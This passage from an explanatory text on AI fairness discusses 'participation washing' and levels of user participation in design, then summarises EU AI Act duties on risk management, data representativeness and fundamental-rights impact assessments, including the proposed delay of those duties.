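Inviting users to take part can make matters worse if the company only wants to look responsible. Critics call this "participation washing". Suppose the hiring company holds a workshop with rejected applicants after it has bought the system, announced its launch date and chosen its metric. It can then advertise that it consulted the people affected, although nothing they said could have changed the result.

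Gibin and colleagues cite a scheme that helps to distinguish such cases by four levels of participation: consultation, to improve users' experience; inclusion, which brings their values into the design; collaboration, in which they choose features; and ownership, in which they take part throughout and help decide what the system is for. EARN gives people a say in the metric, but not in whether the bank should have a model. Twitter's users had no formal role, yet their complaints led to new tests and probably helped to change the product.

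One reply to the critics, suggested by that case, is that even limited participation can reveal facts a company would otherwise miss. Yee and colleagues similarly argue that paying attention to marginalized people's experiences is good science as well as a way to give those people more influence. But this reply only works if the company investigates what people report. A record of each objection, the company's response and any resulting change would help outsiders tell whether the company had investigated.

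### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical care. Article 9 requires a provider, such as the company that develops a system, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system, and take account of problems that emerge in use. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

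Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. Providers must look for biases that could endanger health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them.

Article 27 requires certain organizations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, how those people might be harmed, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A private company that uses AI only to hire its own staff generally doesn't have to do this assessment.

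Under the Act, these duties were originally to apply from August 2, 2026 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Tantalaki and colleagues suggest that maps of expected harms could help organizations with such risk and impact assessments. However, the articles don't prescribe a particular fairness metric or require organizations to interview the people a system affects. A hospital could therefore list patients as an affected group and describe the likely harms to them without asking any of them.
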